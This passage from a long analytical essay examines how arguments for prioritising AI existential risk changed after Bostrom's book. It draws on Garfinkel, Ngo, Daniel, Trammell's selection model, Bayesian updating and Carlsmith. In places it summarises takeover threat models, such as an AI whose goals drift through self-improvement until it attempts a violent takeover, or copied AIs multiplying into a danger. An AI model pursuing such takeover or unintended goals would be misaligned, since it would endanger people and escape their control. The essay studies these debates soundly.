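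Ngo apologised and said he had meant to assess the field as a whole. He listed four changes over the previous decade. Researchers worried more about getting a system to adopt a chosen goal. They paid less attention to self-improvement and more to what happens as hardware grows, and more of them expected a slow takeoff. They considered the alignment of prosaic AI more important and more manageable than before. Finally, critics had attacked the "coherence arguments", which hold that a sufficiently advanced system will pursue some long-term goal insatiably. Ngo warned that he was a newcomer with a limited view of the history, and offered three possible explanations, which can all be true together:

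- Nobody who made the original arguments has changed their mind about them. New people came into the field because of those arguments, then disagreed with them and developed others.
- Some of the original proponents have changed their minds significantly.
- Readers misunderstood the original proponents, or the proponents overemphasised some of their beliefs, so only the emphasis has changed.

He said he would be rather surprised if any one of these accounted for most of all four changes.

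Another reader favoured the third explanation, arguing that early writers did not see how anyone could build a dangerously capable AI directly, so they supposed that a modest AI would do most of the building itself. Then narrow AI systems began to succeed at one task after another. If taking over the world requires five such abilities rather than five hundred, engineers might build them all without relying on an AI to improve itself. A person who reasons this way has dropped the self-improvement premise because events made it unnecessary.

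The first explanation is easy to underestimate, because new members alone can change a group's average view a lot. In a hypothetical field of 20 researchers, 16 expect a sudden jump in capability. Over five years another 80 people join, and 20 of them expect a jump. The share who expect one has fallen from 80 per cent to 36 per cent, though nobody has changed their mind. All 100 still consider AI risk a priority, because people who don't seldom become AI safety researchers. The steady interest that worried Garfinkel in London is partly a result of who joins the field.

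This defends the researchers against the charge of rationalising, but it does less to defend the classic argument. In a later discussion on LessWrong, one reader suggested that different people were now writing about AI risk, and another replied that the newcomers would have used the old arguments if they had found them convincing. That doesn't necessarily follow, because people in a growing field also specialise. A researcher who writes about goals that systems acquire in training may accept everything in Bostrom's book and be working on a problem it didn't discuss. But a researcher who writes that no single project is likely to pull far ahead of the rest of the world has rejected part of the book's case. Ngo thought that newcomers' rejections and established researchers' changes of mind would both count weakly against the importance of AI safety.

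### The dispute of 2020

The fullest debate about who had changed took place on the Effective Altruism Forum in the summer of 2020, when Garfinkel invited questions about his newly released interview with 80,000 Hours. The researcher John Halstead asked whether the community had deferred too much on AI risk, or whether nobody had examined the arguments properly.

In *AMA or discuss my 80K podcast episode*, Garfinkel replied, "I feel that something went wrong, epistemically", but he was not sure what. He remembered a strong feeling, a few years earlier, that AI risk was by far the most urgent problem for people concerned with the long-term future. As he remembered it, people thought the risk was very high, expected advanced AI to arrive suddenly, and gave better than even odds that it would arrive soon. They debated whether to encourage anyone to start a doctorate in machine learning, since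 it might be too late by the time the student graduated. They also found criticisms of the classic argument weak. Garfinkel acknowledged that his memory might be exaggerated and his experience unrepresentative, and he was hazy about his own earlier views. But he was fairly confident that average views had changed over the previous three years. Fewer people expected advanced AI to arrive suddenly or very soon, their concerns had become more varied, and the mood was less gloomy.

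Garfinkel concluded that new evidence could not fully explain the shift in the community's views. Christiano's 2018 essay against a fast takeoff had influenced many people, but Garfinkel saw no reason why someone could not have written it in the mid-2000s. Machine learning had already largely overtaken older approaches to AI by the time Bostrom published his book, so the difference between them was not new information either. If little evidence arrived between the earlier views and the later ones, one set of views was badly founded, and Garfinkel pointed out that this would hold even if the newer views were the mistaken ones. His reasoning also applies whether people changed their minds or the membership changed, because it concerns the community's average view. If newcomers alone moved that average, and they had no evidence that the old members lacked, then one of the two groups had still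 misjudged the evidence.

Garfinkel suggested several causes. People had put too little work into criticising the classic argument in the years just after Bostrom's book, and had deferred to one another too much. They had also often underestimated how uncertain and optimistic prominent members were. If so, part of the apparent change was the community finding out what its leading figures had thought all along. He also mentioned that many less pessimistic people had joined. He did not call any of this a full explanation, and said he was still confused.

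Max Daniel, who moved in the same circles, replied that this mostly did not match his experience. He agreed that people had sometimes deferred to an absurd degree, and recalled some interpreting brief, cryptic remarks they had heard third-hand. He also agreed that the concerns had become more diverse, but he credited this partly to people such as Allan Dafoe raising new concerns and partly to people such as Christiano explaining in public what they might always have believed. He could think of few people who had changed their minds. Most people he knew who had a considered view in 2017 on how soon advanced AI would come, or how likely it was to end in disaster, still held roughly the same view. One influential safety researcher had expected advanced AI extremely soon in 2017 and expected it even sooner a year later.

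Daniel thought that a younger generation had arrived, often trained in machine learning, who tended to agree with Christiano more than with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky founded. Some of them had since become prominent, and he named Rohin Shah, Adam Gleave and Garfinkel himself. On this account, opinion among the authorities on AI risk had changed because different people were now regarded as authorities.

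He also dated the change earlier than Garfinkel did. He thought the main positions of 2020 were already recognisable in mid-2016. By the summer of 2017, at least half a year before Christiano's essay on takeoff appeared, he was hearing staff at key organisations say that something else had replaced the "Bostrom/Yudkowsky model of AI risk". Anyone who dates the change from published documents, as Adamczewski largely had to, will therefore tend to date it late and may mistake the publication of an old opinion for the adoption of a new one.

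Shah commented on Garfinkel's post that his experience was closer to Garfinkel's. He also corrected a mistake, noting that none of the people Daniel had named came to the field with a background in machine learning. Shah had been a doctoral student in programming languages, Gleave had worked on distributed computer systems, Garfinkel was in international relations, and Christiano's doctorate was in theoretical computer science. Shah suspected that they had all turned to machine learning because they disagreed with MIRI's approach and thought the alternative would do more good.

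The correction reverses cause and effect. In Shah's account, the researchers compared the approaches, formed an opinion, and retrained because of it. If they had learned machine learning first and then favored the arguments that matched, their training would have shaped their opinions. Daniel accepted the point and edited his comment. He noted, with some irony, that his own background was in pure mathematics and that he too had long preferred the machine learning approach. He still had the impression that more people with a machine learning background were joining, but he no longer thought this explained the views of the researchers he had named.

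Both men could be right about most of what they remembered, since Garfinkel was describing an average and Daniel was describing individuals. But they disagreed about how common the early pessimism had been, and neither had records to check. Daniel's account gives a reason to distrust such memories. He said that people with different views had sometimes stopped talking to each other, and that for months he had shared an office with colleagues whose opinions he thought badly mistaken without discussing those opinions with them. In a community like that, each member's idea of the average view depends heavily on who they talk to.

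It would help to survey the same people more than once. Sam Clarke, Alexis Carlier and Jonas Schuett surveyed AI safety and governance researchers in 2021 about scenarios for an AI catastrophe. Their results show how opinion was divided at the time, but a single survey of this kind can't distinguish people who abandoned the classic argument from people who never accepted it.

### Some individual histories

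Without such data, the next best evidence is what particular people have said over the years. The most consequential change of mind on record was by Holden Karnofsky, who later led Open Philanthropy. In 2012, while running the charity evaluator GiveWell, he published a long critique of Yudkowsky's institute, then called the Singularity Institute, and argued against donating to it. Daniel cited a September 2016 post in which Karnofsky explained that he had come to take AI risk more seriously. Daniel counted this among the changes with major real-world consequences because Open Philanthropy's grants followed it.

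A sceptic decided that the problem deserved far more attention than he used to give it. His conclusion changed, so this isn't justification drift. In a later podcast interview from July 2023, transcribed by Podchaser (2023), he said he could make the entire case for extreme concern while assuming that AI will never be smarter than a human. He argued that AI need only be as capable as the most capable people, because AI systems can be copied and the copies can work out how to run more copies, until there are enough of them to be dangerous by sheer number.

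Christiano had doubted the jump in 2014, so he had no belief in it to give up by 2019. His estimate of the danger was also lower than those of people who did expect a jump. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he discussed a 10 per cent figure for a narrow kind of failure, in which people try to build an AI that does what they want but it turns out not to be trying to do so. He placed his estimate below everyone's at MIRI and above almost everyone else's in the world. Among these people, at least, those with different reasons also had different estimates. They would all say that AI risk is a priority, so asking only whether it is one would not reveal the difference.

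Garfinkel himself comes closest to the pattern he warned about, as he admitted in London. Although he supported making AI a priority, he did not urge people doing other good work to switch to it.

Ngo's case raises doubt about whether the arguments can be counted separately. In a note he later added to his list, he wrote that he had come to see the first three arguments, and a strong version of the sixth, as facets of one core argument. He calls this the "second species" argument, that people control the world because of their intelligence, so if they build something more intelligent, they may lose that control. He also no longer considered the fourth argument, about the unreliability of human values, a problem of AI safety. The six reasons that had struck him at the conference had become about three: the core argument, misuse, and the weaker claim that anything with such large effects deserves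 study. Readers had noticed some of the overlap from the start. One could not see how the argument about prosaic AI differed from the argument about giving a system a chosen goal, except as an example of it.

If Ngo's later view is right, some of the variety he took as a warning came from describing one worry at several levels of detail. This point deserves little weight, because a broad enough description can cover any set of arguments, and such descriptions leave out the premises people disagree about. For example, the second species argument does not specify whether control passes suddenly to one system or gradually to many.

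Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at MIRI, published If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies in 2025, so a founder's recent argument can be compared with his earlier one. The title states a stronger conclusion than the "plausible default outcome" in the milder reading of Bostrom. In its introduction to an interview with Max Harms, a colleague of Yudkowsky and Soares, 80,000 Hours traces his view to the book's worldview. Harms holds that if engineers give an AI any ambitious preferences about the world, even ones that people share, a loop of self-improvement will distort those preferences until a powerful enough system attempts a violent takeover. Self-improvement, a wrong goal and a takeover are all steps in the classic argument.

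One part of the founders' case differs in emphasis. Yudkowsky and Soares compare training an AI to natural selection, which rewarded reproduction but produced humans who want many other things. This comparison is closer to Hubinger and colleagues' 2019 account of goals acquired in training than to the paperclip story.

Yudkowsky does not say that he changed his mind. He told James Phillips in The Spectator that it was "always apparent" to him that people would reach superintelligence eventually if they kept pushing. People's memories of their own consistency are poor evidence. The book is better evidence, although it was written for the general public and may leave out considerations that its writers privately give weight to. It suggests that the founders mostly kept their argument while other people developed different ones.

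Some people in the field have also come to think the risk is lower than they once did. The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast episode with the AI safety researcher known as davidad, gives his probability of doom as "down to 5%". 80,000 Hours released an interview in June 2026 with Shah, who by then ran AGI safety at Google DeepMind, about that job and where he disagrees with "doomers". Such cases suggest that members of the community can change their conclusions, but they can't show how often this happens, because someone who stops worrying about AI altogether is likely to change jobs and less likely to appear on a podcast about it.

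### Who stays to hear the next argument

The economist Philip Trammell modeled this difficulty in a blog post, which Noosphere89 (2025) quoted at length on LessWrong in *But Have They Engaged With The Arguments?* In his model, people come across an unusual claim and decide whether to hear a first round of arguments. How compelling a person finds an argument depends on its real strength plus a random error. Those who are unimpressed leave, while the rest state their remaining objections and hear a second round in reply, and so on.

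Suppose 1,000 people hear the first of four arguments for a claim, and half of those present leave unconvinced after each one. Whether or not the claim is true, the group shrinks to 500, 250, 125 and then about 62, all of them believers. They can truthfully say that most sceptics have never heard the full case, since 875 people left before the fourth argument. But most of the 1,000 might have remained unpersuaded even if they had all heard every argument.

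Fewer people may leave if the claim is true. If better arguments kept 70 per cent of the audience each time, 240 people would remain instead of 62. The share of the original audience that remained would therefore be informative, but nobody counts the people who left. Observers see only a committed group of survivors, which a false claim can also produce.

Trammell found a more disturbing result for long arguments in which every step looks plausible. If an argument has ten steps, and 90 per cent of the people who reach each step accept it, only about 35 per cent accept all ten. The other 65 per cent reject different steps, and nine out of ten people who considered any one of those steps accepted it. The believers then feel very secure, because a large majority supports them against each critic, although the critics together outnumber them.

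The same process can give a community new reasons for an old conclusion without any member changing their reasons. If the first argument people hear is about an intelligence explosion, those who find it far-fetched leave, including some who would have been convinced by an argument about misuse or gradual loss of control. Once those other arguments circulate, people like them stay. The community then gains members who never believed in an intelligence explosion, but hardly any who reject the conclusion.

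Nuño Sempere (2023) adds, in *My highly personal skepticism braindump on existential risk from artificial intelligence*, that selection works on arguments as well as on people. He is uneasy about estimates such as an 80 per cent chance of doom by 2070, partly because of which arguments people discover and pass on. A group that is already worried has more reason to look for arguments that support its worry, so the people who remain in it may have heard a one-sided collection. Sempere still considers the risk important, but he objects to people treating catastrophe as almost certain.

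Readers of Trammell's model have objected that people who stay longest also hear the most counterarguments. Someone who happened to meet the best argument first will later hear weaker ones and the replies to them, and may end up less confident than at the start. On this view, long engagement partly corrects for the luck that led to it. Garfinkel, for example, spent years on the subject and came to doubt its central argument. How much it corrects depends on whether good criticism exists and reaches people, and Garfinkel complained that there was too little of it in the years after Bostrom's book.

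Raymond Arnold, who writes as Raemon, raised a different objection in a comment on Noosphere89's post. He had at first distrusted the case for AI risk because he could imagine clever arguments convincing him of something false. Over about four years he read the critics, including the economist Robin Hanson. He thought they had engaged with the case without understanding or addressing its main points, and this made him trust them less. Noosphere89 accepted that bad criticism is some evidence for a claim, but thought the selection effect too strong for arguments alone to settle much. Under the model, a believer will also find most sceptics' objections weak, whether or not they are.

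One way to get round self-selection is to have committed sceptics study the arguments at length. A forecasting project did this with superforecasters (people with an outstanding record of prediction) and experts in relevant fields. Participants spent between 25 and 100 hours on the project, with a median of 80 hours for the sceptics and 31 for the concerned group. The median sceptic's estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10 to 0.12 per cent, while the median concerned participant's went from 25 to 20 per cent. Many of those who changed their estimates did not attribute the change to the arguments they had heard. Anyone who claims that proper engagement would persuade sceptics, or that long study would talk believers out of their concern, has to explain these results.

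Another way is to put the arguments to people who never chose to hear them. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports a survey by AI Impacts that did this. In the largest round, 20 per cent of participants raised their probability of doom after reading an argument, 15 per cent lowered it, and 65 per cent left it unchanged. In an earlier round, where each argument came with counterarguments, 21 people lowered their probability, 7 raised it and 12 left it unchanged. AI Impacts called it a "casual little survey of the American public", and the earlier round was very small. Still, the results fit Trammell's suggestion that most people chosen at random would not be persuaded. They also support the objection to his model, since participants on balance moved in the opposite direction when they also read the other side.

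According to AI Impacts, the arguments that most raised respondents' estimates of the probability of doom were about ordinary human processes getting out of hand, such as people misusing catastrophic tools or change coming too fast. Arguments about dangerous new agents ranked lower, and an appeal to expert opinion ranked last. The respondents were members of the public, and researchers may well rank the arguments differently. But a community that recruited widely from people like these would come to talk more about misuse and the speed of change, even if every existing member still believed the arguments that first brought them in.

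## How much a change of reasons should lower confidence

When people stop relying on an argument but keep its conclusion, an observer can lose confidence in the conclusion for two reasons. She loses whatever support the argument gave it. She may also trust those people's judgment less, because they accepted a bad argument and did not change their minds when it failed. Philosophers call information about the reliability of someone's reasoning "higher-order evidence", as distinct from evidence about the subject itself.

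Similarly, if a fingerprint in a criminal trial turns out to belong to someone else, the prosecution loses that piece of evidence. If the police also knew about the mismatch and kept quiet, the jury has reason to doubt the rest of their evidence.

### The support an argument takes with it

Suppose that in 2014 a person sees a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe through a sudden jump in AI capability, and a 2 per cent chance through all other routes combined. By 2020 she has cut the first figure to 1 per cent. She has also raised the second to 4 per cent after reading about misuse and the gradual loss of human control.

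If the routes to catastrophe are independent, her chance of avoiding it is the chance that one route does not lead to it multiplied by the chance that none of the others does. In 2014 this was 0.90 × 0.98, or 88.2 per cent, which left a risk of 11.8 per cent. In 2020 it is 0.99 × 0.96, or about 95.0 per cent, which leaves a risk of 5.0 per cent. Her estimate has fallen by more than half even though she has more arguments than before. Her figure for the other routes would have had to rise to nearly 11 per cent to keep the total risk unchanged.

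Routes to catastrophe usually share premises, so they are not independent. When the probabilities are this small, this dependence hardly affects the total. Her 2020 figure would be 4 per cent if the routes overlapped as much as possible, and 5 per cent if they never occurred together. Overlap matters more to someone who gives two routes 50 per cent each, since the total could be anything from 50 to 100 per cent.

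However, shared premises matter a great deal when one of them fails. Suppose 3 of the 4 percentage points for the other routes come from scenarios in which AI systems have goals their designers did not intend, and 1 comes from misuse and war. Evidence against a sudden jump need not affect any of these. But evidence that halved the probability of unintended goals would halve both the risk from a jump and the 3 points, and the total would fall to about 3 per cent. The number of remaining arguments is therefore a poor guide to how much support is left, because that depends on which premise failed and what else relied on it.

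Garfinkel described a dependence of this kind while answering questions on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2020. He thought an accidental catastrophe would require two failures. Promising methods of teaching AI systems what people want would have to produce systems willing to kill everyone, and engineers would have to miss the problem until they had built a system capable of doing it. He doubted both, but said his doubt about the second was closely tied to his expectation of fairly continuous progress, which would give people time to notice problems. If progress were much less continuous, he would have to raise his estimate of how likely any scenario was that engineers might otherwise have caught.

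Calculations of the chance of survival raise the same difficulty. *What are the odds?* (Grossi, 2025) examines a model by the philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne with four layers of protection. Scientific obstacles may stop AI from becoming extremely powerful, people may ban the research, powerful systems may have harmless goals, or people may detect and disable the dangerous ones. Someone with no idea how strong the layers are might give each a 50 per cent chance of failing if the earlier ones fail. Catastrophe requires all four to fail, so its probability would be 6.25 per cent.

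Grossi pointed out that the best tools for overseeing AI may be AI systems, which would be no help if nobody had learned to align them. If half the possible methods of oversight depend on aligned AI in this way, then oversight fails 75 per cent of the time when alignment has failed. This raises the chance of catastrophe by half, to about 9.4 per cent.

Grossi also considered adding a layer for survival stories that nobody has thought of yet. If that layer has a 50 per cent chance of failing, the original 6.25 per cent falls to about 3.1 per cent. If it contains four separate stories, each with a 50 per cent chance of failing, the figure falls to about 0.4 per cent. He concluded that there is no sensible basis for putting a number on the unknown stories. The opposite happens when people list dangers. If every new entry gets 1 per cent by default, the total grows with the list and shrinks if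 someone merges entries, as Ngo later did with four of his, even though nobody has learned anything about AI.

### A proof with a gap

Garfinkel told 80,000 Hours that losing the classic argument had lowered his credence in an existential accident by about a factor of ten. Other concerns offset only part of that drop. Answering questions on the forum, he gave AI a 0.1 to 1 per cent chance of causing an existential catastrophe in the next century. A reader who collected published estimates said this was the second lowest he had found.

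Another reader proposed as a rule of thumb that people convinced by the classic arguments should put the risk at around 10 per cent, and that people who are unconvinced but expect AI to become very powerful should put it at around 1 per cent. Garfinkel thought this reasonable, though he noted that the numbers were roughly his own. He added that someone fully convinced might be justified in giving a much higher figure. His own estimate had fallen more steeply than the one in the worked example, but he still considered the remaining risk more than high enough to justify a lot of work and concern.

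Other people moved less. One listener to the interview had probably put the chance of a very fast takeoff at 50 per cent immediately after reading *Superintelligence*. The listener's estimate was 10 to 30 per cent before hearing Garfinkel and 5 to 20 per cent afterwards, so the listener had lost much of their original confidence before the interview.

Garfinkel did not think that a flaw in the classic argument made it worthless. He compared it to a mathematical proof with a gap. Such a proof does not establish its theorem, but a reader may still see the idea behind it and suspect that an assumption can be dropped or replaced, or that somebody will fill the gap. For example, in 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough to colour any map so that neighbouring regions differ. Percy Heawood found a mistake in it in 1890, but the theorem was true, and the proof that Kenneth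 Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed in 1976 built on Kempe's method.

In a 2023 podcast interview, Hear This Idea's *Ben Garfinkel on AI Governance*, Garfinkel explained one of the gaps he had in mind. Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis implies that most possible AI systems of a certain kind would have reasons to do harmful things. This does not mean people are likely to build one, because engineers do not choose designs at random. For example, most possible aeroplanes have some of their windows open, but nobody builds airliners that way.

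Garfinkel also imagined training a toy train to stop just before a fork in its track. If someone added a million more branches beyond the fork, almost every possible journey would go past the stopping point, yet training the train to stop there would be no harder. He criticized the early writers for not closing the gap, but he didn't claim that it was impossible to close.

In the same interview, he put the chance that the arguments were like a valid proof with some gaps at perhaps 10 per cent. If they were, filling in the details would lead firmly to the conclusion that catastrophe was very likely. Suppose, using illustrative figures that are not his, that he would then estimate the risk at 40 per cent, but at 1 per cent if nobody could fill the gaps. His overall estimate should be 0.1 × 40 plus 0.9 × 1, or 4.9 per cent, and 4 of those 4.9 points come from an argument that he thinks is probably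 wrong.

This happens to be close to his estimate at the time, which was in the low to mid single digits. He described it as lower than the average in the field, but it was higher than his range in 2020. He still thought the classic arguments were weak, so an estimate can rise even when the argument that once supported it has not become more convincing.

The analogy with mathematical proof is too favorable to the argument in one respect. Mathematicians broadly agree on what counts as a complete proof, so they can tell whether a repair works, but there is no such agreement about what would complete an argument about future technology. A believer can therefore go on expecting the repair indefinitely.

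### What a failed argument suggests about the people who believed it

Garfinkel ended a set of slides on the classic arguments by warning that if the community had failed to notice important problems with them until recently, it should also worry about its ability to assess new arguments. On this view, a failed argument is higher-order evidence about the community's judgment, and it lowers confidence even in arguments that share none of its premises.

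Wei Dai disputed the history, replying that LessWrong readers had noticed many of the problems and that his own pessimism about AI rested mostly on reasons the classic arguments did not capture. Garfinkel agreed that good critiques had existed for more than a decade and named Robin Hanson and Katja Grace among the critics. This supports the judgment of some individuals, but not obviously that of the community. Overlooking a subtle mistake may only be bad luck, but a group that carries on for years after hearing about it has a problem with how it treats criticism.

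Bayes' rule shows how much confidence such evidence should cost. In its odds form, the rule is:

odds after = odds before × (probability of the shift if the concern is sound ÷ probability of the shift if it is not)

The fraction in brackets is the likelihood ratio. "Sound" here means that AI risk is among the most important problems to work on. Suppose someone thinks the concern is as likely to be sound as not, so her odds are 1 to 1. Suppose also that the probability of the reasons changing while the priority stays the same is 0.6 if the concern is sound and 0.8 if it is not. The likelihood ratio is then 0.75, her odds become 0.75 to 1, and her confidence falls from 0.50 to 0.43. If the shift is equally likely in both cases, the ratio is 1 and her confidence does not change.

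So a critic has to show that sound movements change their reasons noticeably less often than mistaken ones, not just that mistaken ones often do. With the same ratio of 0.75, someone who starts at 90 per cent confidence falls only to 87. To bring a person from even odds down to 10 per cent, the shift would have to be nine times as likely if the concern were unsound as if it were sound.

Both probabilities are hard to estimate, partly because the observation combines a change of reasons with a priority that stayed the same. People often change their reasons as they learn about a subject. The unchanged priority is more informative, but only if the community was willing to give up its cause. Such a community would have done so if it had found the main argument wanting and nothing to replace it, so its persistence is some evidence that it found a replacement. If its members would have kept the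 cause whatever they found, their persistence is no evidence either way.

Distrust alone can only remove the confidence that other people's belief had added. Suppose a woman would, on her own, give the concern a 20 per cent chance of being sound, but has moved to 50 per cent because people she respects believe in it. If she learns that they would have believed in it whether or not it was sound, she should go back to 20 per cent. She has no reason to go lower, because their belief gives her no information either way.

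### How many changes are too many

In the comments on his list of six arguments, Ngo and a reader disagreed about when a change of reasons counts against a field. Ngo took such changes as weak evidence against the importance of AI safety. He assumed that the observer had already allowed for the size of the field, since a large field will produce more new ideas than a small one.

The reader answered that even a field working on a real and important problem would see its reasons change somewhat, so only more change than one would expect of such a field could count against it. He accepted that the changes Ngo listed were real, but thought they were no greater than expected.

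Ngo replied that the expected amount of shifting "is not a special point". He had found more shifts than he thought there were, and this lowered his confidence a little, perhaps from thinking the original arguments were "absolutely incredible" to thinking they were "very very good". He did not see how any expectation about important fields could keep that from being a decrease.

Invented numbers help show where each of them is right. Suppose there can be few, some or many changes of argument in a field over ten years, with the probabilities below. The last column gives the confidence of someone who started at even odds.

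| Changes over ten years | Probability if the concern is sound | Probability if it is not | Resulting confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few | 0.3 | 0.1 | 75% |
| Some | 0.5 | 0.4 | 56% |
| Many | 0.2 | 0.5 | 29% |

A person who knows nothing of the field's history, and then learns that its reasons have changed somewhat, goes from 50 to 56 per cent confidence. As the reader said, an ordinary amount of change doesn't count against the field. Ngo, however, had assumed that there were few changes, which would put him at 75 per cent, so learning that there were some has to lower his confidence to 56 per cent. The two men would end up equally confident, but they disagree about which starting point to measure from.

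Both also slightly overstated their case. The reader compared the actual number of changes only with what we would expect from a sound field, and not with what we would expect from an unsound one. If sound fields typically see four changes and unsound ones ten, then five is more than a sound field typically sees but still points towards soundness. Ngo's rule works only if every additional change makes unsoundness more likely, which may not be true when there have been few changes. If researchers had revised no arguments in ten years while the technology changed completely, they would look dogmatic, so a few revisions would be reassuring.

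### Fears about the bomb before it existed

Filling in a table like this with real figures would require knowing how often sound concerns come with many reasons. Beth Barnes's comparison with nuclear weapons gives one example of a sound concern with many possible motives behind it, so an observer should not give that combination a probability near zero.

One case is weak evidence about the ratio, though, especially a case chosen with hindsight. People think of nuclear weapons because the fear turned out to be justified. A fair comparison would also include technologies that people feared for many reasons but that proved harmless. Ngo acknowledged part of the problem when he wrote that there were probably other worries about nuclear weapons that would have been credible at the time but seem silly now. The example also concerns reasons held at the same time, not reasons that replaced one another.

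Garfinkel has given examples that point the other way. He told Hear This Idea in an interview that people who study existential risks had become less worried that climate change would cause an existential catastrophe. Their worry grew when they realised that standard climate models paid little attention to unlikely but extreme feedback loops, and shrank once they looked into those loops.

He said that many people had similarly presumed that a nuclear war would derail civilisation permanently. They then noticed that some regions, such as South America, would probably be relatively all right, and that civilisations had recovered from major collapses before. Nuclear weapons are a terrible danger, as people feared, but the claim that they would permanently end civilisation grew weaker as people examined it. If the case for AI risk went the same way, AI would remain dangerous but might no longer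 be the top priority for people who rank problems by their effect on the very long-term future.

Garfinkel argues that this pattern can arise without bias, because people often see only part of the evidence. Someone who has never thought about bees will think it unlikely that their deaths could cause global havoc. Her estimate rises when she hears that an expert is worried, that bees pollinate crops and that they are dying at an alarming rate. It falls again when she learns that most of the world's food does not depend on bees. People who stop partway through the evidence may happen to have heard mostly alarming facts, and the risks they rank highest will tend to be those where this has happened. Garfinkel observed on the Effective Altruism Forum that the community's concern about different existential risks is correlated with how hard each one is to analyse.

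On this account, the gloom Garfinkel remembered from the years after Bostrom's book and the later loss of confidence in the book's argument could both have been reasonable responses to evidence that came in an unlucky order, though the first estimates would still have been too high.

### Whether history matters once the arguments are on the table

A person who can read the newer arguments for herself might reasonably ask why she should care what anyone used to believe. In the essay *Argument Screens Off Authority*, Yudkowsky imagines a listener who hears a surprising claim about rocks from a famous geologist, and another from a teenage delinquent. With nothing else to go on, he is right to trust the geologist more. But the geologist's reputation is useful to him only because experts tend to believe things for which there are good arguments. Once the listener has the argument itself and can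 judge it, the reputation has little left to add. In the language of probability, the argument screens off the speaker:

P(claim | argument and speaker) = P(claim | argument)

By this reasoning, someone who can assess the claim that AI systems acquire unintended goals in training should do so, whatever its proponents believed in 2014. The principle also keeps her from counting one mistake twice. If she has found the gap in the classic argument and lowered her probability for that route from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, she has no reason to lower it again when she hears that other people abandoned the argument because of the same gap.

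Screening off is complete only if the reader has the whole argument and judges it perfectly. Yudkowsky acknowledged that nobody can ignore authority entirely, because an expert is more likely to know of counterevidence the listener has not heard. Arguments about AI risk also rely heavily on judgement. Garfinkel told Hear This Idea that he saw no clear method for choosing a starting probability, or for weighing an analogy with evolution or an episode in which Microsoft's Bing chatbot harassed its users. Careful people with different background assumptions can therefore reach very different estimates from the same material.

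When so much depends on judgement, evidence about how reliable that judgement is matters, even when the judgement is one's own. A standard example in the philosophy of higher-order evidence is a pilot who calculates that she has enough fuel to reach a distant airport, then learns that she is flying at an altitude where thin air often impairs people's reasoning without their noticing. Her calculation may be correct, and she can see every step of it, but relying on it still seems reckless. Checking it again would not help much, because any impairment would affect the check too.

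David Christensen argues that a person in this position must in some sense set her original reasoning aside and consider how reliable people in her condition are. Thomas Kelly gives more weight to the original evidence. In his view, someone who reasoned well can be entitled to more confidence than someone who made a mistake, even after both receive the same warning. On either view the warning carries some weight, so the history of the person assessing an argument can still be relevant even when the argument is good.

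What the change of reasons implies about a person's judgement depends on which arguments that person accepted, and when. A reader of the newer arguments who once found the classic argument compelling and its critics weak is in a mild version of the pilot's position, because she now has evidence that her feeling of being convinced can mislead her on this topic. Others doubted the jump from the beginning, as Christiano did in 2014. If someone like that finds a newer argument persuasive, the failure of the classic argument is no reason to distrust his judgement and may be a reason to trust it more.

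### Changes of mind that people can see coming

Someone who thinks that today's arguments may fail as earlier ones did should take that into account now. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher then working for Open Philanthropy, discussed this kind of foresight in a 2023 essay written after the release of GPT-4. He had noticed that many people became much more worried about AI whenever an impressive new system appeared. This makes sense if the system surprised them, but if they had expected it, they should already have been that worried.

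As Carlsmith explains, this still allows people to predict the direction in which they will change their minds, though it is often taken to rule that out. Someone who is 99 per cent sure that a candidate has won an election, and is about to read the result, should be 99 per cent sure that her confidence is about to rise. It will rise by 1 point if she is right and fall by 99 if she is wrong, so the average change, weighted by probability, is zero, as consistency requires.

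Carlsmith had broken the rule himself. In an earlier report he put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2070 at 5 per cent, and the chance that the kind of AI that could cause one would be developed at 65 per cent. Together these figures imply a risk of about 8 per cent once such AI exists. When he imagined facing machines that were much better than people at science, strategy and persuasion, he expected to be a good deal more frightened than an 8 per cent risk would justify. He concluded, without any new evidence about AI, that 5 per cent was too low.

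A person can still have good reason to expect her worry to grow for a while. In an example that Carlsmith credits to Katja Grace, someone in a boat thinks there is an 80 per cent chance of a waterfall ahead and a 10 per cent chance that any waterfall is big enough to kill her, so her risk of dying is 8 per cent. If there is no waterfall, there will be a sign a mile before the point where it would have been. She will probably see no sign, and her estimate will then rise to 10 per cent, although she still expects to survive. People who think that advanced AI is likely but probably manageable are in a similar position. They should expect to become somewhat more worried as it approaches, but a jump from 8 to 50 per cent would mean either that they had seen something surprising or that their first estimate was wrong.

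The rule limits how likely a large increase can be. The chance that a probability will ever grow tenfold is at most one in ten, so someone at 1 per cent should give herself at most a 10 per cent chance of ever reaching 10 per cent. Large decreases can be much more likely. A person at 10 per cent can consistently be about 90 per cent sure of falling to 1 per cent, as long as she would become nearly certain of catastrophe otherwise. A tenfold fall like Garfinkel's is therefore unremarkable for someone who began with a low estimate. His later rise is more surprising. If he went from 1 per cent in 2020 to 3 per cent in 2023, he should have given a rise of that size at most a one in three chance beforehand.

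The same arithmetic applies to arguments that may not last. Suppose someone rests 10 percentage points of her estimate on the argument she currently finds best. Because earlier arguments failed, she sees a 50% chance that within five years she will find a serious gap in this one and cut the 10 points to 2. If she would otherwise keep it at 10, its average future value is 6, and she should lower it to 6 now. She can consistently stay at 10 only if she would raise it to 18 when she finds no such gap. If she lowers it to 6 and later finds the gap, her estimate should fall by 4 points. She should not subtract more for the community's record of failed arguments, since the cut to 6 already accounts for it.

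If she expects people to discover dangers that nobody has yet described, she should also include some of that risk in her estimate today. Carlsmith also applied the rule to people who are nearly certain of doom. Someone who is 99.99 per cent confident of doom has to think there is at most a 1 per cent chance that their confidence will ever fall to 99 per cent.

Garfinkel said in 2023 that more scrutiny would probably make people less worried about AI catastrophe. He may well be right, but that is not a reason for him to lower his estimate in advance. In the illustration of the proof with a gap, scrutiny would lower his estimate from 4.9 per cent to 1 per cent in nine cases out of ten and raise it to 40 per cent in the tenth, which still averages 4.9 per cent.

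## Motivated reasoning, conclusions fixed in advance and suspicious convergence

A community can keep its cause however the arguments for it change. Some people choose a conclusion before they look for reasons, and others treat each new consideration as further support for what they were already doing. People who have worked out an explanation may also still find it convincing after the evidence for it is gone.

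### The written bottom line

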